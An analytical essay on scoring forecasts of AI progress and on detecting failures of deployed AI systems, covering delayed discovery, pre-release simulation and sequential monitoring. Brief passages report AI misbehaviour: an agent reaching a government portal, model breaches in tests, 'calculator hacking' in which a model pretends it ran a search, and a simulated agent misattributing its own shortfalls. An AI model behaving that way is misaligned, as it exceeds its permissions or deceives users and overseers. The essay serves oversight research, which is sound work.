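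A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after 50 days, almost exactly a typical release interval. A preliminary ranking based only on database questions appears after about ten days. The databases cover conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia, so a high rank shows general forecasting skill. That skill may not extend to AI progress, where the forecasting record is worse.

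### What forecasters of AI progress have learned so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About three years later, 38 had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four results on AI, along with the average probability that each group had given to what happened:

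| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, but they did not underestimate technological progress in general. For instance, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

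Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

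Since 2025 the institute has also run a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The choice of which experts to believe therefore matters a good deal, but few forecasts have resolved yet to inform it.

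Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later problem sets.

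A reader commented on that post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%, so the result clearly beat the forecast but is much weaker evidence of how far models had improved. When a question asks about the best score, later, lower scores also can't correct a lucky result.

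The panel's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked about the *80% time horizon*, the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures it. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this was already within the range of the median predictions. The best figure had risen by 1.6 hours in 18 days, while the median expert had predicted a rise of 1.9 hours by the end of the year.

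Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and expressed each result as a fraction of the predicted pace. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

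The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the numbers. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider that a worse indicator. They were also grading their own work, and another grader might have made different choices.

By December 2026 the waits looked like this:

| Forecast | Made | Verdict | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
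| Olympiad gold | 2022 | July 2025 | about three years |
| AI 2027's figures for 2025 | April 2025 | February 2026 | ten months |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | November–December 2025 | at least 33%, known soon after the survey; closes at the end of 2026 | about a year |
| Best 80% time horizon in 2026 | April–May 2026 | at least 3 hours 6 minutes, known on 8 May; closes at the end of 2026 | about eight months |
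| Next group of questions from the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2030 | about eight years |

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October and found most of them, including his own, too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees about what forecasters should measure. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's figures implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tasks whose success a program can check, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work.

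Both could be right. A forecaster could underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate what the same models do in an office.

### Many questions about one pace

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament could be anything from a moderate surprise to near-proof of miscalibration, depending on how correlated the results were, which nobody has measured. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. But a general acceleration in AI would raise all four scores together. If the results were as closely linked as the stated probabilities allow, the chance of all four would equal the smallest probability, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the two figures are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

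Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a disagreement among forecasting experts about the underestimates of AI progress from 2022 to 2026. Some regard them as essentially one big correlated failure, which even good forecasters sometimes have, and expect a return to normal. Others suspect that the usual best method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data).

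There isn't enough evidence to decide between them. If a calibrated forecaster names a median for AI progress each January and learns the result each December, progress will exceed the median four years in a row with probability 1/16. Such a run is suggestive, and the size of some misses makes it more so, but people tend to collect the misses that surprised them most.

Asking more questions a year would help very little, because researchers' productivity, company revenue and benchmark scores can all rise with the same underlying pace of progress. At forty questions a year with the earlier correlation of 0.5, reaching 323 effective verdicts would take 166 years. Lifland and Kokotajlo illustrate this dependence by summarising a year's worth of numbers as a single speed multiplier.

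### Early answers are a biased sample

A question such as "Will any model score above 30% this year?" can resolve as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only when the year ends. Anyone who checks the resolved questions before then sees too large a share of "yes" outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 60% chance to each of 100 events happening by 31 December, and the sixty that happen are spread evenly through the year. After three months, fifteen questions have resolved, all as "yes". After six months, thirty have resolved, still all as "yes". The forecaster looks far too cautious until 31 December, when the other forty resolve as "no".

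The direction of the bias depends on the wording. If a developer correctly gives each of 100 safeguards a 90% chance of holding for a year, then after six months about five will have failed. The rest can't count as successes until the year ends, so the developer looks badly overconfident.

In the panel's time-horizon question, a result above a threshold settles whether it will be passed, while a result below it leaves the question open until the deadline. METR's result of 8 May showed that the horizon had passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours, but not whether it would pass the experts' 3.4, since a better model could appear at any time before January. Likewise, if GPT-5.2 had scored 8% on LiveCodeBench Pro, that would not have shown that the median expert was too optimistic about 2026.

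With longer questions, the imbalance can last for many years. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year, which Astral Codex Ten cites as an underestimate. Once mathematicians accept such a proof, the 2040 question can settle as "yes" about fourteen years early, whereas it could not have settled as "no" before 2040.

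Early results are still informative if one also counts the questions that remain open. In the example of 100 questions, the forecaster could also have stated a 15% chance that each threshold would be reached by the end of March. Every question could then be scored in March, with "not yet" counting as a "no" to the shorter question. The alternative is to wait until every question in a group has closed. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 2025 after it had ended, and their multiplier includes slow results as well as fast ones. The Olympiad result, by contrast, entered the tournament's record in 2025 because AI systems succeeded.

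### Whether long questions can be trusted

Long-range questions cover the things that matter most. A legislature deciding whether to require safety testing needs some view of what AI will do over the next decade, and if nobody states a probability, legislators will rely on an unstated one. Stating probabilities also makes disagreements precise. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

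The objection is that such numbers appear to come from a tested method when no test has taken place. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, raises it about extinction forecasts in particular and urges policymakers not to treat them like other quantitative forecasts. The objection does not extend to all forecasting about AI. Arvind Narayanan, one of the newsletter's two writers, advises the expert panel and thinks it is extremely valuable.

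The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions and their views on long-term risk. The settled questions therefore give little reason to prefer the 1% forecast over the 6% forecast, or the reverse. This result doesn't rule out that forecasting skill carries over from short-term to long-term questions, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and that alone would weaken any correlation.

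There is better evidence of skill at ranges of up to a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This supports using good forecasters for questions about next year. It gives much weaker support for relying on a probability about 2100, and none for assuming that forecasters are equally good in a field where they have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress.

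### Splitting a long question into short-dated indicators

Forecasters often deal with the long wait by finding *short-dated indicators*, events that resolve within weeks or months and should change the forecast for the long-term question. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute chose them using "conditional trees", which branch from nearer events to later ones, and reported that the resulting questions about AI risk were more informative than those on existing forecasting sites. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey that asks for forecasts over a single year. The survey helps track whether the world is heading towards a future in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities that brings serious risks.

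Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a serious AI accident by 2030. The indicator is whether outside testers will break the next leading model's safeguards within 30 days of its release. The forecaster thinks this has a 60% chance if the world is on course for the accident and a 20% chance if it is not. The probability of a break is then

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24.

If the testers succeed, the chance of an accident rises from 10% to 25% (0.06 / 0.24), and if they fail, it falls to about 5% (0.04 / 0.76). Within a month, the forecaster can check the 24% forecast of the testers' success against the result and has a reason to revise the 10% forecast of an accident.

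The verdict on the indicator does not test its link to the accident. A second forecaster might consider the indicator irrelevant, giving it a 24% chance whether or not the accident happens and leaving the accident at 10% whatever the testers find. Both forecasters would always get the same Brier score on the indicator, although they draw different conclusions from it. Only accidents, or years without them, can show which forecaster was right about the link.

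The link is also a *conditional forecast*, a probability for one event given another. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found language models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute now tests models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. This gives them many outcomes to check conditional forecasts against, but only for events in a game.

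Indicators can also mislead in the same direction. If a forecaster relies only on benchmarks and Naam is right about real work, all the indicators will point to faster change than employers see. Using different kinds of measurement gives some protection. The model behind AI 2027's successor forecasts originally used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate coding, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds company revenue and how much AI speeds up developers' work.

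Indicators that resolve quickly shorten the wait for each outcome, but there may still be few outcomes. If a new model takes the lead every 49 days, and each leading model provides one outcome, whether testers broke its safeguards within 30 days, then twenty outcomes take about 2.7 years. Counting every major developer's releases would be faster, although one new attack method could defeat several developers' safeguards in the same month.

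## Failures of deployed AI systems that come to light late

A released AI model produces outcomes all day without anyone having to write a forecasting question, because every conversation or task it handles goes well or badly. These outcomes come from the system whose safety is in question, so public use resembles the case of interest more closely than any source considered so far. The number of uses is also enormous.

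A failure of a deployed AI system becomes known only when somebody notices the harm and traces it to the model, which may take months. Until then, a use that ended without incident looks like a success. In the first weeks after a release, nearly every use therefore looks like a success, whatever the true failure rate.

A system with no reported failures so far is therefore not necessarily safe, because some uses may have gone badly without anyone finding out.

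### How much silence is worth

Let q be the share of uses that fail, and let F(t) be the share of failures that somebody discovers within t days. Among uses that took place t days ago, the share with a known failure is then

q × F(t).

Suppose that 1% of uses fail and that the time to discover a failure follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days. An undiscovered failure then has the same chance of being discovered every day, and the fraction of failures discovered within t days is F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/60).

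| Age of the uses | Known failures per 10,000 uses (true number: 100) | Chance that a use with no known failure did fail |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11 | 0.89% |
| 30 days | 39 | 0.61% |
| 49 days | 56 | 0.44% |
| 90 days | 78 | 0.22% |
| 180 days | 95 | 0.05% |

After 49 days, a typical release interval, the apparent failure rate is 0.56%, and a developer that correctly predicted 1% would look too pessimistic.

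At the end of those 49 days, the problem is worse than the table suggests, because most uses happened after the first day. If people used the model at a steady rate, F averages 0.32 over ages from 0 to 49 days, and the apparent failure rate is 0.32%.

A period with no reported failures is some evidence that a deployed system is sound, and how much depends on how quickly a failure would have become known. Suppose a developer gives a 20% chance that a new system has a serious defect, which would take 60 days on average to discover. After 49 days without a report, that chance should fall to about 10%, and after 180 days to about 1.2%. If such defects take a year on average to discover, 49 days without a report should lower it only to about 18%.

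### A correction from online advertising

Advertising companies faced this problem more than a decade ago. Some advertisers pay only when a click on an advertisement leads to a *conversion*, such as a purchase. The company showing the advertisement has to estimate the chance of a conversion, but a person may click today and buy next week. Until then, the click looks the same as one that will never lead to a purchase.

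Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, modeled conversions, such as purchases, that came up to a month after the click. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, report that in Chapelle's data, from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, about half took more than a day, and 13% took more than two weeks. Anyone who counted a click as a failure when no conversion followed within a day would have underestimated the conversion rate by about half.

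Chapelle's solution was to estimate the delay together with the conversion rate. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out his model in full. Let p be the chance that a click ever converts, and let delays be exponential with an average of 1/λ days. Each click contributes one factor to the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole record:

- A click that converted after d days contributes p × λe^(−λd).
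- A click that is a days old and has not converted contributes (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa).

The second expression adds the probability that the user will never convert to the probability that the user will convert but has not done so yet. For a new click, e^(−λa) is close to 1, so the expression is close to 1 whatever p is, and the click has almost no influence on the estimate. For an old click, the expression approaches 1 − p, and the click counts as a failure to convert. The estimates are the values of p and λ that make the whole record most probable. In the full model, both depend on features of the advertisement and the user.

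When F is already known, the corrected estimate of a single rate is the number of known failures divided by the sum of F(age) over all uses. For 10,000 uses that are all 49 days old, this gives 56 / 5,581, or 1%. For 10,000 uses spread evenly over 49 days, it gives 32 / 3,166, which is also about 1%, though the smaller count makes this estimate less precise.

F is rarely known. If the average delay were 120 days instead of 60, a true failure rate of 1.66% would produce the same 56 known failures after 49 days. The timing of the discoveries helps only a little. About 34 of the 56 would surface in the first half of the period if the average delay were 60 days, compared with about 31 if it were 120. Reliably distinguishing the two averages would take nearly 400 known failures.

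In the Criteo data, Safari and colleagues found that Chapelle's method had trouble reaching a stable answer in the first two weeks, when few conversions were known and correction matters most. The delays also looked more like a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of conversion can rise or fall with time, than an exponential one. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) assumes no particular shape for the distribution and learns it from the data.

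Yasui and colleagues instead choose a past date and compare what was known then with what came out later. From this they estimate how likely a conversion of a given age is to be visible already. They then count each visible conversion as one divided by that chance, or about 1.8 if the chance is 56%. An AI developer could do the same with old incident records by checking which of the failures it now knows about were known seven weeks after the release concerned. It would have to assume that failures of the new model come to light as quickly as failures of the old one.

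That assumption needs checking even in advertising. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) studies two companies whose longest conversion delays were 22 and 18 hours, and Criteo data for which it allows for delays of 12 days. The time it takes for failures to come to light could differ at least as much between a coding agent and a medical chatbot.

Waiting until all the outcomes are in removes the need to correct for late ones, but *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) points out that a model trained only on clicks at least 30 days old is badly out of date. Corrections now work well enough to be worth making. In a live test against an existing commercial system, *TWICE* (2026), a method for conversions up to 30 days late, raised the ratio of predicted to actual conversions from 0.961 to 0.990, where 1 would be perfect.

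Advertising has two advantages that AI safety lacks. Companies record purchases automatically and in large numbers, and they can stop counting after a set *conversion window*, such as 30 days. Safari and colleagues assume that hardly any conversions fall outside the window. There is no such limit on how long an AI system's failure can take to surface. If some failures take longer to surface than the observation period so far, the data cannot distinguish a high rate of slow failures from a low rate of quick ones. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) describes the same difficulty in telling conversions that will never happen from those that will happen too late to observe.

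### When serious failures surface later

Lateness does little harm when it is unrelated to the outcome. If a reviewer picks conversations at random and reads each one 30 days later, the delay is the same for good and bad conversations, so the failure rate among those read is an unbiased estimate. The only drawback is the wait, as with a five-day weather forecast.

User reports, by contrast, come only from failures. The correction above handles that if all failures share the same delay distribution, but often they don't. A user spots a garbled table immediately, while a subtle security hole in generated code may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Discovery takes even longer when a model hides what it has done.

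Suppose that minor failures occur in 0.9% of uses and take 20 days on average to discover, while serious ones occur in 0.1% and take 180 days. After 49 days, 84.6% of all failures are known, so a developer with perfect knowledge of the overall discovery curve would divide by 0.846:

| | Minor failures | Serious failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.900% | 0.100% | 1.000% |
| Known after 49 days | 0.822% | 0.024% | 0.846% |
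| After the overall correction | 0.972% | 0.028% | 1.000% |

Although the corrected total is exactly right, the corrected rate of serious failures is still three and a half times too low. Correcting each kind of failure separately would fix this, but in 10,000 uses only two or three serious failures would be known by then, too few to estimate how long such failures take to surface.

Early reports can also be biased the other way and exaggerate the share of serious failures, because a failure that shuts down a hospital's computers will come to light faster than a slightly wrong summary. Serious failures that are hard to notice are the worst case for a safety estimate.

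Discovery also depends on how hard people look for failures. If a developer introduces better monitoring in September, it may reveal a backlog of failures from the spring. A chart of failures by date of discovery would then make the system appear to get worse in September, although only the monitoring had changed. Plotting failures by date of occurrence avoids that mistake, but makes the most recent months look too good because some of their failures have not been found yet.

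### Occurrence, discovery and disclosure

A failure has at least three dates: when it happened, when the developer found out, and when the developer told anyone else. Three incidents from 2026 show how far apart these dates can be.

| Incident | Occurrence | Disclosure or confirmation | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent reached an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
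| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April onwards | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| An incident at Google | May | September | 93 to 152 days |

Some of these dates are known only to the month, hence the ranges. The Anthropic breaches happened during the company's own tests rather than in a product in public use. In all three cases, disclosure took longer than a typical release interval.

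OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August, so discovery took 44 to 74 days, and disclosure to the government took another 10 to 40. OpenAI could correct its own forecasts from August, while the Australian government had to wait until 10 September. F therefore differs between observers, and an outside forecaster's F is slower unless outsiders find the failure first.

Three cases can't establish the typical delay. Incidents that developers find and report within hours attract less attention, so a list like this one can overstate the delay. It can also understate it, because a list drawn up in 2026 can't include an incident from May of that year that stays hidden until the following spring. The cases do show that delays of around three months occur at companies that are actively looking for such problems.

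Discovering a failure can have two stages, noticing that something is wrong and working out the cause. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested the second stage with language models that ran the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. If the model failed to deliver a customer's full order, that customer quietly ordered less over the following weeks. When the shelves were empty, the sales records did not show how much walk-in shoppers would have bought.

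Nine leading models played 323 of these 90-day periods in which customers reacted to shortfalls. The model wrote down in only 69 of them (21.4%) that falling orders were connected to its own earlier shortfalls, and in only 12 (3.7%) did it also protect all its customers within three days of writing this. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the decline on outside demand rather than its own shortfalls on day 33, and did not act until day 71. These figures exclude cases where a model understood the connection but didn't write it down, and some models had little to correct because they had protected their customers from early on.

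### What an absence of failures can rule out

For rare and serious failures, a developer often has no known cases at all. If each of n independent uses fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

If a system is used 10,000 times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. On its alignment blog, OpenAI applies the same calculation to 100,000 sampled conversations, in which a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million uses without a failure.

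The rule assumes that every failure among the n uses would be known. If only a share F of failures has come to light, the limit becomes 3/(n × F). With the 60-day average delay and no known failures, the limit is 5.4/n if all the uses are 49 days old and 9.5/n if they were spread evenly over the past 49 days.

The limit also holds only if the uses are independent and resemble future uses. Suppose 100,000 uses come from 1,000 companies, each running 100 nearly identical tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 within each company. The effective number of independent uses is then about 1,980, and the limit rises from 0.003% to roughly 0.15%. Even a very large number of ordinary conversations can't establish a limit on the failure rate under an attack that nobody has tried yet.

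### Rates predicted before release and observed afterwards

OpenAI has made a direct comparison between the misbehaviour that it predicted for a new model and what it later observed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they applied to GPT-5.4 as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
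2. Let GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, run the same check on real GPT-5.4 conversations from days 7 to 21.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. These came after the release but were still blind, because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. That was 46 days after the first forecasts, slightly less than a typical release interval. The results became public on 16 June, when OpenAI published its summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*.

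Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and observed rates across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases that the team analysed in retrospect. The median error was a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were correct in 7 of 13 (54%).

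The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others, and a forecaster who merely repeated the previous model's rates would get much of that right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller error than this simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less.

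The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

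The researchers also report two mistakes they found after seeing the outcomes. Both had made the simulation look better than it was against one of the alternatives. Correcting them weakened its advantage over the usual tests on exact rates (p = 0.047), and the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation. Their candour makes the other results more credible, but the same company made the forecasts, owned the data and measured the outcomes.

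The outcomes arrived quickly because the checking model read a random sample of conversations, without waiting for anyone to complain. Good and bad replies were therefore judged after the same delay. This removes the discovery delay for anything visible in a conversation, including the model's private reasoning, but not for harm that happens later and elsewhere, such as a bug that appears once a program is running. The sample also left out business customers, programmers using the coding product and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Since the same model judged both the simulated and the real replies, the comparison would miss any misbehaviour that the model consistently overlooked.

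Fast checks can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated their detection limit at about 0.003%. The 3/n rule would give 0.0004% for that sample. Their limit is higher because they assume that the search reliably finds a behaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and because they allow for up to ten unknown kinds at once. OpenAI adds that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to turn up a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance is about 10%, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

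Each release also provides only twenty verdicts on forecasts, however many conversations each verdict is based on. Even if all twenty categories were independent, 323 verdicts would take 17 releases, or more than two years at one release every seven weeks.

### Watching a system that keeps changing

A developer that samples conversations continuously could raise an alarm as soon as the failure rate exceeds an agreed level. If it ran an ordinary statistical test every day, it would eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dubey and Huo (2026) avoid this in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* by using an imaginary gambler who bets that the failure rate is above the agreed level.

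Suppose the system is allowed to fail in 1% of uses. The gambler starts with $1, doubles the money after each failure and loses about 1% of it after each success. If the true failure rate is 1% or less, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. If the true rate is 2%, the money reaches $20 after about 770 uses on average.

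If the developer counts every use without a reported failure as a success and learns of only 56% of failures, a true failure rate of 2% looks like 1.1%. The gambler then tends to lose money, and the alarm will probably never sound. Dubey and Huo therefore require a settled answer on whether the system failed for every use on which the gambler bets, though the operator can decide beforehand to leave some uses out.

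They tested the method on a question-answering system by replaying a benchmark with various changes to the questions or the system. All 210 runs with harmful changes set off the alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 runs with harmless changes or no change did. The method's guarantee covers late answers only while the system stays the same. When they replaced the model with a weaker one and set its error threshold from the old model's results, the system missed 15.4% of correct answers against a target of 10%. Using fresh results from the new model lowered the miss rate to 8.9%.

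## Controlled experiments, from human trials to automated test runs

Researchers can run an experiment on a model before its release and choose when to collect the results. To find out whether a model would help a beginner with dangerous work, for example, they can give it to some beginners under supervision, withhold it from others, and compare the results. A developer that waits for failures in use can't choose when they appear, and it learns nothing about a model it has not released.

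People who use AI may be keener or better trained than people who don't, and either could explain a difference in their results. With *random assignment*, something like a coin toss decides who gets the AI. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference in results too large for chance is evidence of the AI's effect.

The drawback is that these trials need many people. Each person produces a result either with the AI or without it, so the experimenter can compare only averages. Measuring a single success rate of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes 323 people. Measuring the difference between two such rates with the same precision takes about 646 in each group, or nearly 1,300 in all. Each group must be twice as large because the uncertainty in both averages contributes to the difference.

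### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI systems were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether such a model would help a novice in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025 to work on five tasks without guidance. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three tasks in a core sequence. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

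Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Forecasters had expected more successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, taken before the results were known. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates were 27% with models and 12% without. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. For the internet group, a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the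 time, so that forecast may have missed by chance.

The forecasters also implied that models would multiply the success rate by 27/12, or 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore showed that they had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but not that they had overestimated how much AI would help in relative terms.

The small number of successes caused this ambiguity. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

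The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both findings suggest modest help. However, the researchers designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one.

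One individual task showed a significant benefit among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but not among all 153 (p = 0.059). With four secondary tasks, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck alone would be about 19% if the tests were independent.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the main result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That is a fair reading of the absolute numbers, but it is less convincing for the ratio of success rates with and without the models. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, so very few novices with these models could have completed the sequence in eight weeks.

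### Six stronger models before publication

Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Six models released between the end of August and that date each scored higher in the Epoch AI table than every model released on an earlier date: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. They came out on four dates, because the two versions of GPT-5.2 appeared together, as did Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI later re-estimated the scores and put Opus 4.6 just below GPT-5.2 Pro, which reduces the count to five.

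Faster publication would have helped, but not enough, because the sessions alone took 57 days, longer than the typical interval between model releases. The available models changed even during the trial, as participants started with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left.

Some of the results should stay relevant longer than others. The 6.6% success rate without language models does not depend on which model is newest, so it remains a useful baseline for similar novices. In the trial, models with excellent written test scores did not clearly help users in practice, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring laboratory skill from newer models' scores. But the upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models and users in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case, since newer tools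 make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

A developer deciding about a current model therefore can't cite the trial as evidence that the model is safe. If the developer predicted that its new model would double novices' success rate, the 2025 result would neither confirm nor refute the prediction. Epoch AI's index can't test the prediction either, because it measures general capability and not how much a model helps a novice at a laboratory bench.

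### Developers who expected to work faster

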